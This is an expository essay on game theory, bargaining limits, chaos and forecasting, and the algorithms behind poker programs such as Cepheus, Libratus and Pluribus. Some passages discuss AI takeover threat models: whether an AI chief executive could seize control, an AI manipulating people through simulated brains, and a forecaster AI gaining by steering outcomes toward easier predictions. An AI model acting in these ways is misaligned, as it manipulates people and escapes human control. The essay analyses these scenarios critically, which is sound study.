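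A good reply to this argument is that Bob could keep his skill secret. If Ann believes she is in the mixed equilibrium and tosses a coin, Bob goes straight whenever she swerves and swerves whenever she goes straight. They never crash, so both average 2.5 instead of 2. Secret prediction therefore helps Bob, but using it may reveal it. After ten rounds Ann would notice that Bob had done the opposite of what she did every time, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. He could hide his ability by sometimes ignoring a forecast, but he would lose some of the benefit.

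In a two-player zero-sum game, being able to predict an opponent does not harm the predictor, even if the opponent knows about it. If Bob can foresee Ann's coin in matching pennies, he wins a penny every round, even if she knows he can. A program that had learned the value of prediction only from such games would not have learned that being known to predict others can harm a player in other games.

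Information about facts can leave players worse off, just as information about people can. Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir studied such cases in *On the Value of Information in a Strategic Conflict* (1990). Suppose Ann guesses aloud whether a face-down card is red or black, and then Bob guesses. If they agree, each gets £2. If they differ, whoever is right gets £6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Bob does best to disagree, and each averages £3. If Ann has seen the card and Bob knows she has, he copies her and both get £2. If she has seen it in secret, he still disagrees, and she gets £6 every time.

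A forecast can also hurt people who are not trying to outwit each other. In a 1971 paper on the private and social value of information, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that early public knowledge can destroy insurance. Two farmers who know that one of their fields will flood, but not which, would both sign an agreement to share the surviving harvest. If a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, the farmer with the dry field will refuse. Beforehand, both would therefore prefer not to get the forecast, unless it came early enough for them to save the crop.

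### Bargaining over a secret price

Unlike players in Chicken, bargainers usually don't know each other's payoffs, because a seller has good reason to hide the lowest price she would accept and a buyer has good reason to hide the highest price he would pay. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how much bargainers lose as a result.

Suppose Ann owns a painting that Bob might buy. Its value to each of them is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100, and the two values are independent. Each knows only their own value. Both could gain from a sale whenever the painting is worth more to Bob, which happens half the time. In those cases, it is worth an average of £33.33 more to him than to Ann. Someone who knew both values could therefore arrange sales that created an average gain of £16.67 across all cases, including those with no sale.

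In one simple procedure, each writes down a price, and if Bob's is higher, the painting sells at the average of the two. Myerson and Satterthwaite use an equilibrium of this game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had found. In it, Ann asks for two-thirds of her value plus £25, and Bob offers two-thirds of his value plus £8.33. If the painting is worth £40 to her and £60 to him, she asks for £51.67 and he offers £48.33, so there is no sale and they lose a possible gain of £20. Each has struck the best balance between getting a good price and risking the sale, so neither has miscalculated.

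Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can avoid such losses entirely. They only had to study procedures in which neither side can gain by lying about its value, because any bargaining procedure can be converted into one of these with the same outcome. A mediator asks both sides for their true values in confidence, then makes the moves that each would have made under the original rules. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, and would already have done so.

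People have reason to report honestly only if their own report cannot move the price in their favour. A mediator who wanted every worthwhile sale to happen could pay Ann the highest price she could have asked without losing the sale, which is Bob's value, and charge Bob the lowest he could have offered, which is Ann's. Both would then report honestly, but the mediator would lose an average of £16.67 per pair, which equals the value the sales create. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any procedure that makes every worthwhile sale needs at least this large a subsidy if both parties are free to walk away.

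Under the best procedure without a subsidy, Ann sells to Bob only if the painting is worth at least £25 more to him than to her. This happens in 9 cases out of 32, and the average gain in those cases is £50. The expected gain is therefore 9/64 of £100, about 84% of the maximum possible, which is one-sixth of £100. The split-the-difference game achieves the same expected gain in the equilibrium above. The table compares this with other rules.

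| Rule | When a sale happens | Average gain | Share of what is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows both values | Bob's value is higher | £16.67 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | Bob's value is at least £25 higher | £14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of £50 | Ann's value is below £50 and Bob's above | £12.50 | 75% |
| Broker who maximizes his own profit | Bob's value is at least £50 higher | £8.33 | 50% |

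A fixed price requires no calculation from either party and achieves 75%. The best possible procedure adds nine percentage points, and a faster computer cannot improve on it. The last row shows that who runs the procedure can matter more. A broker who controlled the sale would allow it only when the two values were far apart, and would keep half of the gains from the few sales that remained.

Calculation cannot get around the theorem, but information or good faith can, because the theorem holds only under certain conditions. If a computer could learn from past purchases that Ann's value was below £50 and Bob's was above it, a price of £50 would always produce a sale. Two people who told each other the truth and split the difference would also realize the entire gain. The bound of 84% applies to people who shade their prices whenever they gain by it, so two negotiators with better software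 might realize less of the total gain than two honest amateurs.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with only a few possible values. If Ann's value is either 1 or 4 and Bob's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely, the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" leads to every worthwhile sale. Real bargaining is usually more complicated and often covers several things. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, mentions negotiations over patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements, and treats private information as a serious obstacle to mutually beneficial deals.

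### Could a computer replace the market?

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, thought computers had settled an old argument about planned economies. In the 1930s, critics had objected that a planner would have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations to set prices correctly. Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that an electronic computer could now solve them in "less than a second". He regarded the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device. He also allowed that some economies might have equations too complex for any computer.

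Later work supports his last concession. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, lists finding market equilibria as another problem in PPAD, and Daskalakis cites proofs that it is among the hardest in the class when goods complement each other, as printers and ink do. But this does little to help the case for markets, because if no fast method exists for finding the right prices, buyers and sellers cannot find them quickly by trading either.

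Friedrich Hayek's objection was about the equations' inputs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much economic knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of a half-empty vessel or a foreman's knowledge of which machine is about to fail. No planner has all of this knowledge in one place, and much of it is out of date by the time anyone writes it down.

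Sensors and electronic records have weakened that objection since 1945. A computer can now track every ship and many machines without asking anyone. The lowest price Ann would accept for her painting is much harder to record, because she may never have told anyone and has a reason to lie if a planner asks. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore supports Hayek with a point his argument did not need. People would not always want to tell a central computer the truth, even if they could send it everything they know instantly and for free.

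However, the theorem applies equally to two people haggling in a market, and a government planner like Lange's can compel people to take part, which a haggler cannot. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had found ways to make every worthwhile trade happen, with honest reports and no subsidy, if participants cannot refuse to take part. Under compulsion, some people would enter the scheme expecting to lose by it, and no amount of calculation would prevent that.

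In a market with many buyers and sellers, a single trader can hardly move the price by bidding less or asking more than they would really accept, so the losses from secrecy shrink toward zero. Electronic stock exchanges use computers to match orders in a fraction of a second, but traders still decide what to bid, and they lose their own money when they get it wrong.

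## Limits set by unpredictable systems

Ann knows the secret minimum price she would accept for her painting, but nobody knows whether it will rain in London six weeks from today. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some facts about the future are impossible for any intelligence to predict, even one with unlimited computing power and memory.

Heninger and Johnson wrote for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term prospects of AI. They think machines may not improve much on people at some tasks because nobody can do them well, unlike tic-tac-toe, where machines can't improve much because people already play perfectly. Their argument is based on chaotic systems, in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time, so a tiny error in measuring the present soon becomes a large error about the future.

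### Three disks and a ball

An AI Impacts piece analyzes an idealized game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, form a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. A ball bounces among them without friction, and the player wants to keep it there for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball is a small distance *d* off its intended line when it reaches a disk of radius *R*. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that is tilted slightly differently, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this, so the ball leaves at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to its intended path. By the time it has crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, it is off by at least

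2*Ld*/*R* = (2 × 5 × *d*)/2 = 5*d*.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. After twelve bounces, an initial error the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> m, grows at least 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the disk's center could miss it completely.

Faster calculation does not help here, because the path can be worked out with school geometry. A more precise launch helps, but each extra bounce requires five times the precision. A millionfold gain in precision adds only eight or nine bounces, because 5<sup>8.6</sup> is about a million. The error outgrows the disk's radius at the fourth bounce if the launch is accurate to a tenth of a millimeter, and at the twelfth if it is accurate to the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise.

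AI Impacts treats the atom's width as a limit set by quantum mechanics. That is doubtful, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow far greater precision for something as heavy as a steel ball. But the difference hardly matters, because even with another millionfold gain in precision, the prediction would fail at the twenty-first bounce.

### Forty years of weather forecasts

Weather is the standard example of chaos, yet forecasts have improved a good deal. The American Economic Association's article *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reports that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, and that three-day forecasts of a hurricane's path had become more accurate than one-day forecasts were forty years earlier.

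Computers could help because weather forecasters, unlike the pinball player, also make calculation errors. A simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks and approximates what happens inside each one, and a faster computer can use smaller blocks. An AI model trained on past weather might reduce these errors further, but it would still start from imperfect measurements of today's weather.

Weather forecasts gained four days in forty years, or one day per decade. If compute per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a dollar bought about 17 million times as much calculation in 2021 as in 1980. Better measurements also contributed to the four-day gain. Heninger and Johnson guess that forecasts improved steadily because exponentially more computing went into an exponentially harder problem. They put the present limit at about ten days,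 beyond which simulations do worse than the historical averages for the same place.

Extending the range of forecasts by one day per decade may still be very useful, because three days' warning of a hurricane may be enough to evacuate a city when one day's warning is not.

Averages also remain useful when detailed forecasts fail. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next June, but an insurer can use records from past Junes to price a policy for an outdoor wedding. Similarly, Libratus could not predict the next card, but it knew the odds of each one. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, so a planner does not have reliable odds either.

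AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon stop matching the original, so an AI could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of remarks on a simulation of them and picking the one that worked.

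Chaos is a strong objection to plans that need a long chain of exact reactions. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which sets off events that end in factories able to kill everyone. Chaos is a much weaker objection to ordinary persuasion. Heninger and Johnson consider it an open question how much chaos in neurons affects what people do, and some habits are predictable. If Bob calls 80% of Ann's bets, she can profit from that without knowing what his neurons will do.

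### Barak and Edelman's case against the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman apply similar reasoning to companies and governments. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, and assume for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that plans over years. They still doubt that such an AI could take control from humanity.

The AI's opponents would have AI tools of their own, so the paper describes a hypothetical contest between a firm run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers.

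Barak and Edelman next argue that the human side's tools could be very powerful without having long-term goals of their own. An engineer's bridge design can be checked before the bridge is built, but a ten-year company strategy can be fully tested only over the ten years. They expect developers to train AI mostly on tasks that can be checked early, because a system learns very little from a reward that comes only at the end of a long plan. A company also can't return to an earlier position and try again, as a chess program can. If each step has a 10% chance of ruining the plan, for example, only about one attempt in 200 survives fifty steps.

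Chaos is the basis for the premise that greater skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. A sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin at short range, but its errors grow further ahead until it does no better than the rule. Some evidence from social forecasting fits this. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues found that social scientists' forecasts over a year were on average no more accurate than those of simple statistical models.

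If these premises hold, an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with good AI tools. But the premises are not equally strong. The limit on predicting pinball follows from geometry, whereas the premise about training is a judgment about methods from the time of GPT-3, and better methods could overturn it.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, heads of firms with at least 250 employees 6.7, and members of parliament 6.4. They argue that if raw intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, but the heads of these firms scored only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

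These figures don't show much about AI. Lawyers and judges, whose work Barak and Edelman consider shorter-range, averaged 6.8, almost the same as the heads of large firms. Among chief executives, scores rose with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, as we would expect if intelligence helped more in bigger jobs. AI Impacts suggests that firms may accept somewhat less intelligence to get another quality, such as charisma. The scores also come entirely from people, so we can't infer from them how a mind far outside the human range would do.

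AI Impacts accepts that chaos lowers the benefit of extra intelligence but thinks Barak and Edelman's conclusion is probably wrong. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and finding good rules of thumb for inherently unpredictable things still takes skill. On this view, the AI's advantage would be smaller than many people expect, but not close to zero.

### Planning without long forecasts

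Professional pinball players rarely need to predict a dozen bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so a player who can predict one shot at a time can keep going for hours. AI Impacts concedes that professionals score mostly this way, but also claims that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without predicting what will happen. The professionals' play shows that that claim does not follow from the twelve-bounce limit, although the limit still holds.

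However, they need a ramp. Some machines release extra balls after a few successful ramp shots, probably to make the game chaotic again. A human opponent who expects to lose a predictable contest also has reason to make it chaotic.

Frequent correction can work even where there is no predictable region to stay in. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by moving whenever it starts to tip. Similarly, a device might return the pinball to within a tenth of a millimeter of its intended line after every crossing between disks. In the simplest case, where each bounce multiplies the error by exactly five, the error would never exceed half a millimeter. If the device could act only after every fourth crossing, the error would reach 6 cm, and the ball could miss a disk before being corrected. Faster hardware helps directly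 here because a controller that reacts quickly needs a much shorter forecast.

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can change course. The decision-maker in their model tries to stay close to a moving target, as a firm does when it adjusts its output to changing prices. Every period, she receives new forecasts for all future periods. The cost of an adjustment rises with the square of its size, so one change of two units costs twice as much as two changes of one unit each. Early warning saves money by letting her adjust in smaller steps.

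Millner and Heyen gave a decision-maker a fixed total of forecasting accuracy to divide between near and distant periods. She did best by putting most of it into the next one to four periods and very little beyond ten, even when adjustments were very expensive. This is because distant events eventually become near ones, and a good short-range forecast can then make up for earlier errors. When Millner and Heyen ignored this effect, long-range forecasts often looked more valuable than short-range ones.

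The result holds only when people can revise their decisions. A farmer cannot switch crops mid-season, so a forecast covering the whole season may be more useful to him than an excellent one for next week.

Millner and Heyen's model weakens the premise that better information processing adds little to long-term success when decisions can be revised. An AI chief executive that forecast each quarter slightly better than its rivals could pull ahead over twenty years without an elaborate plan. But the model does not refute Barak and Edelman's point about people with AI tools, who could use good short-range forecasts too. To outperform them, the AI would need some further advantage, such as checking and adjusting the business every minute while the human chief executive does so once a week.

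An agent may also be able to control an outcome that it cannot forecast, although the chaos argument assumes that control requires foresight. If a pinball player could open the machine and block the gap between the flippers, she would never lose the ball there, however badly she predicted its path. Similarly, Bob no longer had to predict Ann in Chicken once he had locked his steering wheel.

Millner and Heyen's model does not test this reply, because its decision-maker cannot influence the target she follows. They say the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than a world deciding how much to emit. Control also depends on access to the system, which calculation may not provide. A brilliant player who can only press the buttons cannot block the gap. In politics or war, other people hold many of the controls and may use them to resist.

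AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their interventions every day as new uncertainties grew. Even a carefully planned one-time intervention would soon have unpredictable effects.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can hear a forecast and act on it, whereas predicting a pinball's path doesn't change it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later von Neumann's co-author. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

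Suppose a radio station forecasts how full a beach will be, and its listeners dislike crowds. Without a forecast, the beach would be 80% full. If the station announces *P*%, the beach fills to 80 − 0.6*P* percent. An announcement of 80% keeps so many people at home that the beach is only 32% full. If the station announces 32% the next day, the beach is 61% full. But if it announces 50%, the beach is 50% full, and the forecast is correct even though everyone has heard it.

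Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps. In the beach example, attendance cannot be lower than the forecast if the station announces 0%, or higher than the forecast if it announces 100%. Because attendance changes continuously as the announced figure rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. The economist Herbert Simon used the same kind of proof for election polls that influence voters.

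If people's behavior does not change continuously with the forecast, a correct forecast may not exist. For example, if everyone goes to the beach when forecast attendance is below 60% and stays home otherwise, any announced forecast will be wrong.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model can find it only by knowing how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the station's listeners reacted only half as strongly as it assumed, an announcement of 50% would produce a beach that was 65% full, and the correct announcement would be about 62%. The station can calculate either figure in seconds, but to choose between them it needs to know how strongly its listeners will react. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic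 events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Data on past reactions can supply some of the missing knowledge. Perdomo proved that a program that makes public forecasts and observes what happens can learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average. The method works even when people's reactions change abruptly, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits and the program can choose among forecasts at random. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

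Forecasts that match outcomes on average can still be far off every day. At the beach with the 60% threshold, the station could announce 59% on just under six days in ten and 60% on the others. Its average forecast would equal average attendance, although the beach would be either full or empty every day. Perdomo treats matching on average as the weakest version of the guarantee, and stronger versions check the forecasts in more ways. But he shows that forecasts can pass very demanding checks and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

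A forecast of bank runs can be correct without indicating which months will bring one. Depositors in a run are what Palacio-Vera calls "trackers", people who copy what they expect others to do, because each wants to withdraw their money if the others are about to. Forecasting a run can therefore make one more likely. Suppose the chance of a run in any month is 10% plus 0.8 times the chance that a forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50% every month, the chance is 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 50%, so the forecast is correct but the same for every month.

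The forecaster can get a better score by being slightly wrong. If it announces 0%, the real chance falls to 10%, and if it announces 100%, the real chance rises to 90%. A common score for such forecasts is the average squared error, where lower is better. It is 0.25 for the correct announcement and only 0.10 for the other two. When a forecaster cannot influence events, this score rewards it for stating what it believes, but here the score also rewards it for making events easier to predict.

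*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* identifies this problem for AI systems that make forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the AI's beliefs after the AI announces it. In the bank example, 50% is a fixed point, but an AI trained only to minimize its squared error would do better by announcing 0% or 100%. It would get the same score whether it prevented most runs or caused them. More computing power would only help it find those two announcements sooner.

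## What poker programs achieved and what they cost

A forecast of a bank run can help to cause one, but nothing a poker program does can change the next card in the deck. Poker is therefore a good place to measure what calculation buys. Between 2015 and 2019 programs went from solving the simplest form of the game that people play competitively to beating professionals at the most popular one, and the computing bill fell from millions of core-hours to thousands. (A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour.)

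### The rules and the unit of winnings

In Texas hold'em each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up on the table. Players bet in four rounds, one before any shared card appears and one each after the first three, the fourth and the fifth. At each turn a player folds (gives up the hand), calls (matches the largest bet so far) or raises. If two or more players remain at the end, the pot goes to whoever can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the shared ones. Before each deal, one player must put a sum called the big blind into the pot, and another must put in half as much. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every raise. In no-limit hold'em a player can bet anything up to all of their chips.

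Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used for all win rates below. With a big blind of $100, a rate of 50 means $5 a hand. In the two-player game, someone who folded every hand would lose 750 to an opponent who always raised. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) cites 50 as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

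Luck has a much larger effect than that. The result of a single hand of two-player limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5,000, so even after 10,000 hands luck still shifts a player's average by about 50 in either direction. Results vary even more in no-limit poker, so the matches below lasted tens of thousands of hands or used statistical methods to remove some of the luck.

### Learning from regret

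The programs in this section compute their strategies with versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that four researchers at the University of Alberta published in 2007. The program plays practice hands against itself. After each hand, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative to its decisions would have done. It can do this because it controls both sides and can therefore calculate how the other side would have replied. An action's regret is the running total of these differences for that action.

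If the regrets so far at one decision are +3 for calling, +1 for raising and −2 for folding, the program calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds. It ignores negative regrets and chooses among the other actions in proportion to their regrets. If calling would break even in the next practice hand, raising would win four chips and folding would lose one, this mixture is worth ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 1 chip. The program subtracts that 1 from each action's result and adds the difference to the action's regret.

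| | Old regret | Old probability | Result | Change | New regret | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | +3 | 75% | 0 | −1 | +2 | 33% |
| Raise | +1 | 25% | +4 | +3 | +4 | 67% |
| Fold | −2 | 0% | −1 | −2 | −4 | 0% |

The program repeats this at every decision, over millions of hands or more. Its final strategy is usually the average of its strategies over all the rounds. In matching pennies, two such programs may keep switching between heads and tails in response to each other, but their average strategies approach fifty-fifty. In any two-player zero-sum game, the averages approach an equilibrium. Brown notes in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* that the upper bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error can take four times as many rounds.

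Regret minimisation also needs much less memory than the linear programs that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel introduced. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets, while that of the linear programs grows with the square of that number. In 2005 linear programming could solve a poker game with about four million information sets, and by 2012 regret minimisation could solve one with 38 billion.

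Small changes to how a program weights its rounds of calculation can help more than a faster machine. Brown gives the example of a choice between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round the program picks each a third of the time and averages −333,333. It then computes each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the average. The first two actions have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, so they look almost equally good. One leading version of the method needs 471,407 rounds before it always picks the action worth 1. Giving later rounds more weight, so that round 100 counts a hundred times as much as round 1, reduces this to 970. Such large losses are less common in real poker, where the same change made the calculation about three times as fast.

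### Cepheus and what "essentially solved" means

Two-player limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. It has about 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, or 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> after merging symmetric cases, such as hands that differ only in the names of their suits. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game. In January 2015 the Alberta group announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em.

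Cepheus used a variant that resets every negative regret to zero. In the example above, folding would enter the next round with a regret of 0 instead of −4, so the program would start folding again as soon as folding did better than its mixture. The calculation went through the entire game 1,579 times, taking about an hour each time. It used 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or about 900 core-years.

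Bowling and colleagues calculated that a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Cepheus. They call a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play could not distinguish the strategy from an exact solution. They define a lifetime as 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, against an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy. After that many hands, an opponent with a true edge of one thousandth of a big blind per hand would still have about one chance in twenty of finishing behind. Cepheus's expected loss is just below that threshold, so it meets their definition.

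The solution also settled some old arguments among players. The dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and should almost never open by just calling.

Researchers also tested older programs against the near-perfect Cepheus and found that match results can understate a program's weaknesses. Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals in 2008, lost only 22 a hand to Cepheus, but the best possible counter-strategy would have won 235 a hand from it. Alberta's 2009 competition entry did slightly better against Cepheus than its 2008 entry, although its exploitability had risen from 267 to 441. An equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit weaknesses, so a program with large ones can still lose to it slowly. Most of the evidence for the no-limit programs below comes from match results.

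People did worse against Cepheus than the old programs did. Visitors to a website played 3.6 million hands against it and lost an average of 170. Most never finished a 100-hand match, so many were probably not trying very hard. The most successful fifth of those who played at least 500 hands still lost 87.

### Why no-limit poker needed something else

The two-player no-limit game that researchers use gives each player $20,000 a hand and allows bets in whole dollars. The game is far too large to solve in full, so programs solve a simplified version, called an abstraction, which allows only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. *Libratus*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes a program of the same name whose abstraction reduced the game from 10<sup>161</sup> decision points to about 10<sup>12</sup>. On the last betting round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible combinations of cards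 into 1.25 million groups. The solution to the abstraction is called the blueprint strategy.

More training brings the blueprint closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game, but that equilibrium is not an equilibrium of poker. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Bob's blueprint covers only bets of $100 and $200. In the one-round game solved earlier, Bob should call a $100 bet half the time and a $200 bet a third of the time. If Ann bets $150, he should call 40% of the time. If he rounds her bet to $100 or $200, he will call too often or too rarely, and she can profit from either mistake. Longer training does not help, because the blueprint does not contain a $150 bet.

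Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program, had trouble with such bets when it played four professionals in 2015. It lost about 733,000 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 9 a hand. The loss was slightly too small to rule out luck with 95% confidence.

DeepStack, developed at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, solves the next part of the hand afresh at every decision instead of following a blueprint. It looks ahead a limited distance, then uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth at that point, given what each player could believe about the other's cards. According to its designers' 2017 paper in Science, DeepStack won about 490 thousandths of a big blind per hand over some 45,000 hands against 33 professionals, far more than luck could explain.

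That rate is over three times Libratus's, but DeepStack's opponents were professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game. Brown, Sandholm and Amos add in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that DeepStack was never shown to beat the best earlier programs, although its training took over a million core-hours. Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, so they had an interest in the comparison.

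### Libratus

Libratus follows its blueprint only for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it solves the rest of the hand in much finer detail. Chess programs have always worked out moves during the game, but this is harder in poker because the right play can depend on what would have happened in a different part of the game.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain this with a coin game. Ann tosses a coin and only she sees the result. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50p if it shows heads and costs her 50p if tails, or she can ask Bob to guess. She pays him £1 if he is right, and he pays her £1 if he is wrong. If Bob always guesses heads, Ann sells on heads, asks him on tails and averages 75p. If he always guesses tails, she averages 25p. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which reduces her average to zero.

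If the prices are swapped, so that Ann gains 50p by selling tails and loses 50p by selling heads, Bob should guess heads three-quarters of the time. When Ann asks him to guess, he faces the same coin and the same stakes as before, but his best strategy has changed because the prices at which she could have sold the coin are different. A program that studied only Bob's guess could not find the right strategy, however long it calculated.

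Libratus deals with this by adding an imaginary choice at the start of the part it is about to solve. For each hand that the opponent might hold, the opponent can either play on or take a payment equal to what the blueprint says that hand is worth. The payment plays the same role as the sale of the coin. It makes the program look for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off with any hand than under the blueprint, so far as the blueprint's estimates are accurate. Whenever the opponent bets again, Libratus repeats the process for the exact amount and doesn't need to round it. (To save memory, it skips the safeguard the first time it solves a hand.)

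Brown and Sandholm tested the method on three scaled-down versions of poker. Re-solving the final round with the safeguard cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in all three, but re-solving without it made exploitability much worse in one. In another small game, solving for an unexpected bet size instead of rounding it cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119.

Libratus's developers tested it with and without subgame solving against their own older program, Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer poker championship. Without subgame solving, Libratus's blueprint lost by 8, plus or minus 15, so the two programs were about equal. With subgame solving, Libratus won by 63, plus or minus 28.

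The match against people took place over 20 days in January 2017. Dong Kim and Jason Les had played Claudico, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou joined them. The conditions favoured the four players, who chose the schedule, took as long as they liked over each decision, compared notes and spent hours each evening analysing the day's hands with software. The organizers dealt the same cards twice with the seats reversed, so that neither side could get better cards overall.

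Libratus beat four professional players by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, or about $1.76 million in chips. The 95% margin of error is 77 thousandths, and Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck alone at 0.0002. Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

The professionals' search for weaknesses helped Libratus improve. Each night, it picked about three opening bet sizes that they had used often and that its blueprint covered poorly, then computed proper replies to them. These replies would have worked against any opponent, but Libratus could not have prepared for every bet size in advance, so it used the professionals' bets to decide where more computation was worthwhile.

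### Looking only part of the way ahead

Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which was feasible only in the later rounds. A chess program instead looks several moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is, but this method doesn't carry over directly to poker. For example, suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and Ann chooses first and hides her choice. At equilibrium Bob plays each option a third of the time, so rock, paper and scissors are each worth zero to her. If her program looks one move ahead and uses those values, it may choose rock every time, and Bob would then switch to paper.

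In 2018 Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos solved this by letting the opponent choose how to play on from the point where the search stops, for example by following the blueprint or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. If the searching program's play becomes lopsided, the opponent can exploit it with one of these continuations, so the program learns to avoid that play. In a shortened form of hold'em, search with only one continuation did worse than rounding an unexpected bet. With 16 continuations, it did almost as well as if the bet had been included from the start. Solving to the end of the hand would have done slightly better, but would have required a calculation about 10,000 times larger.

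Modicum, which was built with the method, trained for 700 core-hours and played on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory, taking about 20 seconds a hand. It played against Baby Tartanian8, which had used about two million core-hours, and Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, which had used about 250,000. Neither opponent calculates during play.

| Modicum's win rate | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
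|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Each column isolates the effect of calculation during play. A few seconds of it per hand took the same low-compute blueprint from clear losses to narrow wins. Brown and colleagues thought Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus, and they did not test it against leading professionals.

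### Pluribus and games without a guarantee

Pluribus brought depth-limited search to six-player no-limit hold'em. As in Modicum, each remaining opponent chooses among four continuations where the search stops, but Pluribus also chooses among them itself, which makes its play less timid. Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has.

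Pluribus also estimated its opponents' cards. It started with all 1,326 two-card combinations equally likely and revised the odds after each betting round, assuming that opponents played as it would. Its estimate could therefore be wrong for someone who played very differently. It did not learn how individual opponents played, and its strategy stayed fixed throughout.

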